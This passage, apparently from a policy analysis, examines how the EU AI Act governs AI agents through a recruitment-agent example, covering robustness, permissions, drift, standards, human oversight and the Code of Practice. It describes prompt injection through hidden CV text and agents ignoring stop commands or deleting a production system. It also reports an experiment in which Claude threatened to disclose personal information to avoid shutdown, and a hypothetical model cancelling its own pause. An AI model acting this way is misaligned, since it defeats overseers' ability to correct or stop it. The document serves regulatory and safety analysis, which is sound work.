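They consider robustness the best fit for agents, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change and doesn't need a single right answer. But they object that the Act treats it narrowly, as a matter of backup systems, fail-safe plans and biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. That treatment would mostly not cover an agent whose objectives shift or that reaches its goal by unacceptable means.

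Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup plans are only one way to achieve this. The wording also seems to cover an applicant talking the recruitment agent into a better ranking, as Anthropic's employees talked the shopkeeper agent into discounts. Providers lack a test for deciding when an agent is resilient enough.

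### Why permissions belong outside the model

Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or performance. An applicant could do this by using white text on her CV to tell the agent to rank her first. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

The Act probably covers attacks that hide instructions in the content an agent reads, though it gives providers little help in stopping them. It names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and a CV with hidden instructions fits that description reasonably well. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the attacks the Act names, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, are older and more familiar threats. They mention a case in which hidden instructions in web content manipulated Google's Antigravity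 agent into harmful actions.

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can't meet this requirement by telling the model what not to do. The model may ignore a prompt such as "do not delete files", especially after an attack. The restriction has to be in the interface between the model and its tools, so that the forbidden action is unavailable. For example, the recruitment agent could have permission to read applications, write to a shortlist and propose interview times, but not to send email. It then couldn't send email even if a CV contained instructions to do so.

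They add that the provider must not give the agent wider access than the person using it has. Otherwise, a recruiter who isn't allowed to open staff medical files could get their contents by asking the agent. The provider must also restrict open-ended abilities, above all the ability to run arbitrary code. They suggest issuing credentials only for the action the agent is about to take, and authorising each tool call separately.

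The Act doesn't mention interfaces or credentials, so this is their inference from a general requirement. The inference is persuasive, because a control that an attacker can switch off with a sentence is hardly resilient. However, Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and others which found that current defences do not prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions it properly holds. The recruitment agent has to be able to rank people, so hidden text can still corrupt the ranking, and someone has to check the results to discover that.

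### When a changed agent needs a new assessment

Before selling the agent, the French company must show in a conformity assessment under Article 43 that the agent meets all these requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. The result applies to the agent as assessed, which raises the question of how much the agent can change afterwards.

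Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

Much of an agent's variable behaviour doesn't meet this definition. Nannini and colleagues' examples are choosing a tool from a documented list, learning from context within a session and retrieving documents to answer a question. Such behaviour is part of the product if the provider tested and documented it in advance. But an agent that retrains itself on the hospital's data changes its model. If the provider did not foresee and test the retraining, any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification.

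New tools and new models fall between these cases. If the French company connects its agent to a search of applicants' social media, the agent will use information that the assessment probably didn't cover, and the risk of discrimination will increase. That looks like a substantial modification. A new version of the underlying model may also change every ranking. The company can plan for this by staying on one version and repeating its tests before it switches. Writing "the model may change" in the documentation should not be enough to make a change "planned", although the word could be read that loosely. The company is still responsible for meeting the requirements after a planned change.

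Changes that come from the agent's memory are harder to deal with, because no one decides to make them. Suppose the agent remembers which candidates the hospital's recruiters preferred, and over six months it comes to favour graduates of two nursing schools. Nannini and colleagues call this emergent drift. The term also covers an agent finding unexpected uses for its tools, or combining them to do things outside its documented purpose.

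Nannini and colleagues compare drift with the test for software changes in the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product law. Under that test, an update makes a new product if it changes the original functions or performance in a way the manufacturer did not anticipate, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The test suits a firmware update, which has a date and an author. Drift has neither, and because the hospital is still using the copy it bought, no one supplies the product or puts it into service again. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

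### Whether drift keeps agents off the market

From this they draw their strongest conclusion, that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. A conformity assessment covers a range of behaviour. If an agent can leave that range without the provider noticing, the provider can't show that the agent is still accurate and robust, that people can oversee it, or that its logs and monitoring work. The provider therefore can't show conformity, and without conformity it isn't allowed to sell the agent.

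Nannini and colleagues called this "the current legal position" in April 2026, but the postponement has since made that description out of date. The core requirements have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, so the argument will matter again in December 2027. It will matter less for agents already on the market by then, which are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent whose behavior drifts because of what it stores in memory still has the same design, so it stays exempt.

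The argument applies only to agents whose drift is untraceable. Nannini and colleagues describe the minimum measures they think would be enough. The provider would save dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a review, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Without such records, they say, the provider can't tell drift from the ordinary randomness of a language model.

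The French company could do most of this. It could wipe the agent's memory after each vacancy, or keep the memory and have the agent rank the same two hundred invented applications every week. If graduates of the two nursing schools began to rise in the rankings, the company would notice and could restore an earlier version. This would also cover much of the monitoring after sale that Article 72 requires. The check could still miss something, because agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring, as research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues suggests.

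Fixed limits without such tests would not be enough, because an agent that can only read applications and write a shortlist can still drift into discrimination. Logs alone would not be enough either, because they record what the agent did but do not show whether its behaviour is still within the assessed range.

The conclusion is harder to avoid for more open-ended agents. Nannini and colleagues say that no methods have yet been published for measuring drift in systems of several cooperating agents. They cite a study by Rath that did measure such drift, but found that it develops unevenly and that current monitoring tools are not built to detect it. The Act, however, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and as much resilience as possible, and neither standard requires proof that all drift has been detected. An authority could reasonably accept imperfect monitoring for a modest agent,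 but would have much less reason to do so for one with permanent memory, an expanding set of tools and no record of earlier versions.

The provider also depends on the hospital, because the hospital decides which mailboxes and files the agent can reach. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a deployer's only duties relating to performance are logging and monitoring. They consider this too little for the party that has perhaps the most control over an agent in use.

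### The standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards should turn phrases such as "appropriate level" into something a provider can test. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. Following them is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, a system that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

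| Standard (prEN marks a draft) | Articles | What it could settle for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 17 | The company's procedures, including monitoring after sale |
| prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | How its autonomy affects the risk assessment |
| prEN 18284 and prEN 18283, data and bias | 10 | How to test its rankings for discrimination |
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and oversight | 12–14 | Which steps to log and what to tell the hospital |
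| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which measures of performance to use |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | Where to enforce limits on its permissions |

Work on the standards is late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows an original deadline of April 2025, a second of August 2026, and delivery in the second half of 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on the most delayed drafts if the public enquiry on them goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then wait for the next version. If a reviewer points out that a draft overlooks agents, the correction may therefore have to wait for the second edition.

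The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The French company can use it to show that its procedures comply, but not that its agent ranks nurses fairly.

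The cybersecurity standard, which matters most for an agent's permissions, will miss the end-of-2026 target. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The Commission must then review the standard before citing it, a step that took about three months for EN 18286. At that pace, the standard would be ready before the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment. If it is delayed again, the rules will apply anyway, because the legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses.

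It is less certain that the standards will be useful for agents. Most of the drafts were still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they deduced much of the expected content from the Act. They report that the drafters have publicly recognised the special difficulties of agents, but that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the cybersecurity working draft. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks, and how to manage data that an agent collects continuously.

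Without a cited standard, the French company would have to show directly that its agent meets the Act's general wording, and a market surveillance authority could disagree with it about what level is "appropriate". Existing international standards would not give it the same protection. Companies can certify their management of AI under the best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people outside it, such as the nurses.

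## Human oversight and the stop button

The hospital also needs someone who can supervise the recruitment agent while it works through the nurses' applications. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable people to do so.

### What the provider has to make possible

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires this oversight to be effective while the system is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that sends rejections on its own needs more oversight than one that only drafts them.

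The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, the overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily;
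- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Typing "stop" into a chat window may not be enough to halt an agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. A reliable stop button, like limits on permissions, has to work outside the model, for example by revoking the agent's access to the mailbox.

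### What the hospital has to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An assistant who can see that the agent is making mistakes but needs a manager's permission to halt it lacks that authority.

The hospital must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. So if recruiters find signs that the agent marks down older applicants, the hospital probably can't just ignore the rankings and keep using the agent to book interviews.

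The better reading of Article 26 is that the hospital, as deployer, must carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies but can choose how to staff them. The article protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would be odd wording if implementation were optional. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it is optional, because the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and, where necessary, suspension. If the measures are binding, how much they require depends on the provider's instructions. "A recruiter must read every rejection before it goes out" creates a clear duty, while "use with appropriate supervision" lets the hospital do almost as it likes.

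### Approval, supervision and review

People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work. The agent can wait for the recruiter to approve each action, such as an email or a booking. It can also act on its own while she watches and can interrupt, or finish before she checks the results. Developers often combine these approaches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run alone until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then pause to ask a person.

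Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to monitor the system and interrupt it while it is in use. Reviewing the run afterwards can help them reverse a bad result, but it isn't enough alone, because nobody can interrupt an agent that has already finished.

Article 14 does not generally require human approval before each action. Its only explicit rule of this kind, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

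Other systems may still need approval if no weaker measure would match the risk. Nannini and colleagues point to a "rule of 2" adopted by the Spanish data-protection authority, under which an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting individuals, all at once. A recruitment agent that reads strangers' CVs and sends rejections does all three. The rule comes from data-protection guidance and does not specify when the human should step in, but it is a useful test of whether an agent needs closer oversight.

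Many agents in use already have frequent human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Checking this often is practical for short tasks, but it takes a lot of human time when an agent works quickly for hours.

### How long approval takes

If an agent took 300 actions an hour and a reviewer needed 30 seconds to check each one, an hour of the agent's work would take 2.5 hours to review. The hospital would need two or three people reviewing full-time to keep up with a single agent.

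If only the 5% of actions that are irreversible need approval, the reviewer has 15 actions to check, which takes 7.5 minutes. This saves a lot of time, but it assumes the software can identify irreversible actions in advance.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether an action can be undone. Opening a CV changes nothing, and a rejection can't be taken back once the applicant has read it. But reversibility often depends on other systems, which the agent's provider may never have seen. Changing an applicant's status from "open" to "closed" can't be fully undone, because the hospital's personnel system automatically emails everyone whose file is closed. Deleting a document is reversible only if there is a backup.

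Sorting errors quickly reduce the time saved. Suppose the software misses one in ten irreversible actions and wrongly flags one in ten reversible ones. Each hour, the reviewer has 42 actions to check, which takes 21 minutes, and an average of 1.5 irreversible actions go ahead without approval.

Yan tested a related kind of sorting, in which a language model read the names and descriptions of 100 unfamiliar tools and labelled what each could do, such as send, spend or delete. It agreed with human annotators on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the model may do better on ordinary ones. But it labelled what each tool could do in general, and whether an action is reversible often depends on the particular file or recipient.

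A provider can make more of an agent's actions reversible instead of predicting which ones are irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preferring drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. The French company could hold all rejections in an outbox until five o'clock so a recruiter could read them together before any went out. This would not work for an interview the agent conducts by live chat.

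The 7.5 minutes also don't include checking the other 285 actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that less supervision moves the work of verification rather than removing it, because someone still has to set the agent's limits beforehand and validate and repair its results afterwards. A bad ranking can be reversed only if somebody notices it before the hospital fills the post.

### Halting after an irreversible action

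Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward. An agent that places orders or executes transactions may do things nobody can undo, and there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. They report, for example, that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and triggered a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A stop button would have been little use after the deletion. Article 14 would probably not have applied to Kiro anyway, because coding agents are not normally high-risk.

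In their longer paper with Kolt, they distinguish shutting an agent down from rolling it back to an earlier state. They argue that an emergency shutdown requires someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a safe state to return to. They add that people may be unable to follow agents that work at superhuman speed, particularly when several interact, and that close oversight removes much of the reason for buying an autonomous agent.

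Article 14 requires the stop button to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. It lists the ability to reverse an output separately, and both apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The objection about safe states partly depends on reading the article as requiring that stopping the agent also undo the damage. If the two are separate, the recruitment agent halts safely if it sends nothing more, releases the interview slots it was holding and leaves a list of what it has already sent. The recruiter can then write to anyone the agent wrongly rejected. The Act doesn't define "safe state", so an authority could take a stricter view.

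The point about triggers is also weaker than it looks. A person can press a stop button without having foreseen the reason, although she does need to notice that something is wrong. Automatic triggers can also be crude. The French company could suspend its agent after it sends ten rejections in an hour, without predicting why it might send that many.

Even a perfect stop button works only after the agent has done something wrong. If the first wrong action is serious and irreversible, the control has to come before it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls an approval request that arrives after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". The requirement of proportionate oversight is a good argument for demanding prior approval or a fixed limit in such cases, but Article 14 leaves the provider to work this out.

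### Built-in limits and alarms

Gardhouse and Oueslati also complain that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention. They think meaningful control of agents depends more on technical infrastructure, such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

The Act provides for some of this infrastructure. Article 12 requires logging, and Article 14(3) includes oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". It also describes mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene" as essential, where appropriate. A cap on the number of emails fits the first description, and an alarm for sudden changes in the rankings fits the second. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties of their own, but this one supports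 the natural reading of Article 14.

Gardhouse and Oueslati are right that people remain central to oversight. Article 14(4) sets out what natural persons must be able to do, so a provider can't comply with automatic controls alone. Much therefore depends on how well people supervise agents.

### How well people supervise agents

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that deployers and affected people may wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly. Recent experiments suggest that operators miss many of them.

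In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a fault that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they resolved the hidden fault in only 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results (39%). When they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

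They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those eleven tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which is probably far more than a hospital recruiter would see, and rare faults may be even easier to miss.

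*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a smaller test of supervision during a run. Twelve employees of a large technology firm had an agent do three web tasks at the same time. They could watch its browser, take over, or edit its plan, and the agent needed their approval before taking irreversible actions. The results were still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much worse the agent would have done unsupervised.

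Asking people for fewer approvals, as in the invented example, may not make them more careful with the rest. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated personal agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately, another left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

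The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then often approved the agent's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The three designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not explain why this group blocked less. Still, the result shows that asking a person at the right moment is not enough if that person approves actions they should refuse.

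Human reviewers look even worse in figures from Anthropic about Claude Code, the coding agent it sells. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, as the company acknowledges. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a more revealing test by Anthropic in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic used such results to justify making automated review the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

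People may also overestimate how careful they are. In a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often, so their attention may partly shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

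All this strengthens the case for automatic controls. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions could count as a built-in measure under Article 14(3) and would leave the recruiter fewer things to check. She would still need to be able to monitor and stop the agent, because the classifier also makes mistakes.

### What makes oversight effective

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed after the first three tasks. Participants' average confidence on tasks with hidden faults barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, although the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. That improvement may have come from seeing their own mistakes or from having more practice.

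*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on the provider and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital recruiter with twenty minutes to review sixty applications will rely on the agent's ranking regardless of what she has read about bias in the manual. The hospital controls her workload, and its duty to give overseers the "necessary support" should arguably include enough time.

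Her competence may also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills people need to supervise them. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, and the evidence on AI agents is still early. But a recruiter who hasn't assessed an application herself for a year is unlikely to be good at spotting a bad ranking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and preserving their skills. The hospital could preserve its recruiters' skills by having them rank some applications before they see the agent's list.

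Authorities will find it hard to check whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests suit documentation or accuracy better than "effective" oversight. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether they recover from failures.

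As in the programming experiment, the hospital could insert invented applications with obvious errors, such as an unregistered nurse at the top of the list, and count how many its recruiters catch. The provider could also measure how much human review its agent needs, which the accuracy figure in the instructions may not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

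## What providers of the most capable models must do about agents

The American laboratory whose model runs the French company's recruitment agent has had duties under the Act since August 2025. These duties apply to the model whatever its customers use it for, so they also matter for coding agents and office assistants that are not covered by the high-risk rules. The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

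### Which models pose systemic risk

Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. An agent deleting one firm's database would not normally meet this definition, but a model's tendency to delete databases might if the model runs agents at thousands of firms.

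The European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to enter the category. One is to have high-impact capabilities, as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25).

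Training computation is only a rough guide to what an agent can do. A model can do much more with a terminal, a memory and several hours to work than it can in a single reply, but the threshold is the same in both cases.

A model can also be covered by designation, which takes more account of this difference. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. In its help-desk entry on agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be "decisive". But it must still find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a model would not qualify merely because people build agents on it.

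The threshold may also catch too many models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the Code of Practice. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but the Act in force after the Digital Omnibus still has the original figure.

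### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the basic duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. All providers must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

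Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

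The article does not mention agents. It also does not specify how much risk is too much, or what a provider must do if it cannot reduce a risk far enough.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these four duties into ten commitments with detailed measures. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The article reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code also gives it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had broken the law.

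Euronews (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, which the Commission updates as it confirms signatures, lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Probably fewer companies use the Safety and Security chapter than signed the code, because several of the smaller signatories may have no model with systemic risk.

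Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that he said go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. xAI must do the same for the duties covered by the chapters it did not sign.

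### What the Code asks about agents

The Commission's entry on agents refers to four passages in the Safety and Security chapter.

| Passage | Subject | What the provider does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, points 5 and 7 | Ability to operate autonomously; long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising | Treats them as possible sources of systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.3.3, points 1, 4 and 12 | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI | Treats them as possible sources of systemic risk |
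| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Realistic conditions for testing | Must match likely misusers' skills and the expected use |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents" | May choose them as a safety measure |

Appendix 1.3.1 covers the model's capabilities, while Appendix 1.3.3 mostly covers the conditions in which it works. The same model poses a different risk when a person must approve every command than when it has administrator rights and can communicate with ten other agents. The provider has to consider both appendices when it identifies risks, but neither limits how autonomous a model may be. Nearby points that the Commission does not cite are at least as relevant, including the ability to evade human oversight and tendencies to seek power or collude with other AI systems.

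Appendix 3.2 probably has the most practical effect. It covers *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. The provider must be at least as skilled at this as the people who might misuse the model. It must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it plan, remember and act. Expected use includes the uses the provider plans and any known uses of similar models that it can't rule out for its own. For example, a provider that knows its competitors' models already administer servers can't test its new model only in a chat window.

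Even the number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 67% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8^5). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers report about their tests. It records practices including flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and scores for five attempts in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

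Measure 5.1 is much weaker on agents. It requires safety measures that are appropriate and hold up under attack, and gives eight examples. The example about agents lists model identifiers, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. A provider can ignore this example if its other measures are good enough.

### From a test result to a release decision

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines *loss of control* as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

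An experiment by Anthropic, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, shows how such a risk can arise in an agent. Anthropic put Claude in a simulated company, gave it access to internal emails and told it to pursue a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, reasoned that this would stop it from pursuing its goal, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment gives providers good reason to test for resistance to shutdown, although it doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in practice, because the company and its managers were fictional.

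Suppose the American laboratory wants to know whether agents built on its next model would stop people from pausing them. It first needs a written safety framework, which it must confirm at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out when the laboratory will run lighter tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The laboratory must also include an estimate of when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. An outline on the website of METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, also lists readiness for serious incidents and a log of changes. The laboratory gives the AI Office the full framework within five business days of confirming it.

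For loss of control, the Code requires the framework to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The laboratory might put a model in tier 1 if it can't cancel a scheduled pause even when told to, in tier 2 if it can, and in tier 3 if it can do so while administrators are trying to stop it. The laboratory also chooses the threshold for release. For example, it might release a tier 2 model only if the model cancels a pause uninstructed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs.

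Next, the laboratory tests the model in a scenario. An agent is repairing a company's servers when it reads that an administrator will pause it at noon, before it can finish. It has permission to edit the schedule. When testers ask the model in a chat window whether it would cancel the pause, it always answers no. When they give it a terminal and the repair job, it cancels the pause in 6 of 200 runs, or 3%, which is thirty times the laboratory's limit. At that rate, if customers paused such agents 10,000 times a day, about 300 of those pauses would fail.

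The Code also requires the laboratory to minimise the risk that the model recognises a test and hides what it can do, or deceives its testers in some other way. The testers need enough time and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the laboratory searches early but can't appoint a qualified one.

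The laboratory can also do without outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's process, provided there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. That exception is unlikely to help here, because the laboratory has found a tendency that could materially increase the risk.

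After the tests, the laboratory estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Because the model fails the laboratory's own criterion, Measure 4.2 forbids the laboratory to proceed as planned. It must withhold the model or restrict its release, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It could train the model to accept pauses, or at first give access only to vetted customers. In its own agent products, it could also move the pause control out of the agent's reach, but other companies that build on the model would have to do this themselves.

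If the retrained model cancels no pauses in another 200 runs, that doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the statistical "rule of three", if something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident only that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 1.5%. The laboratory would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support its limit. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty but lets the provider choose its size. Even 3,000 runs without a failure would be poor evidence if the model behaved better whenever it detected signs of a test.

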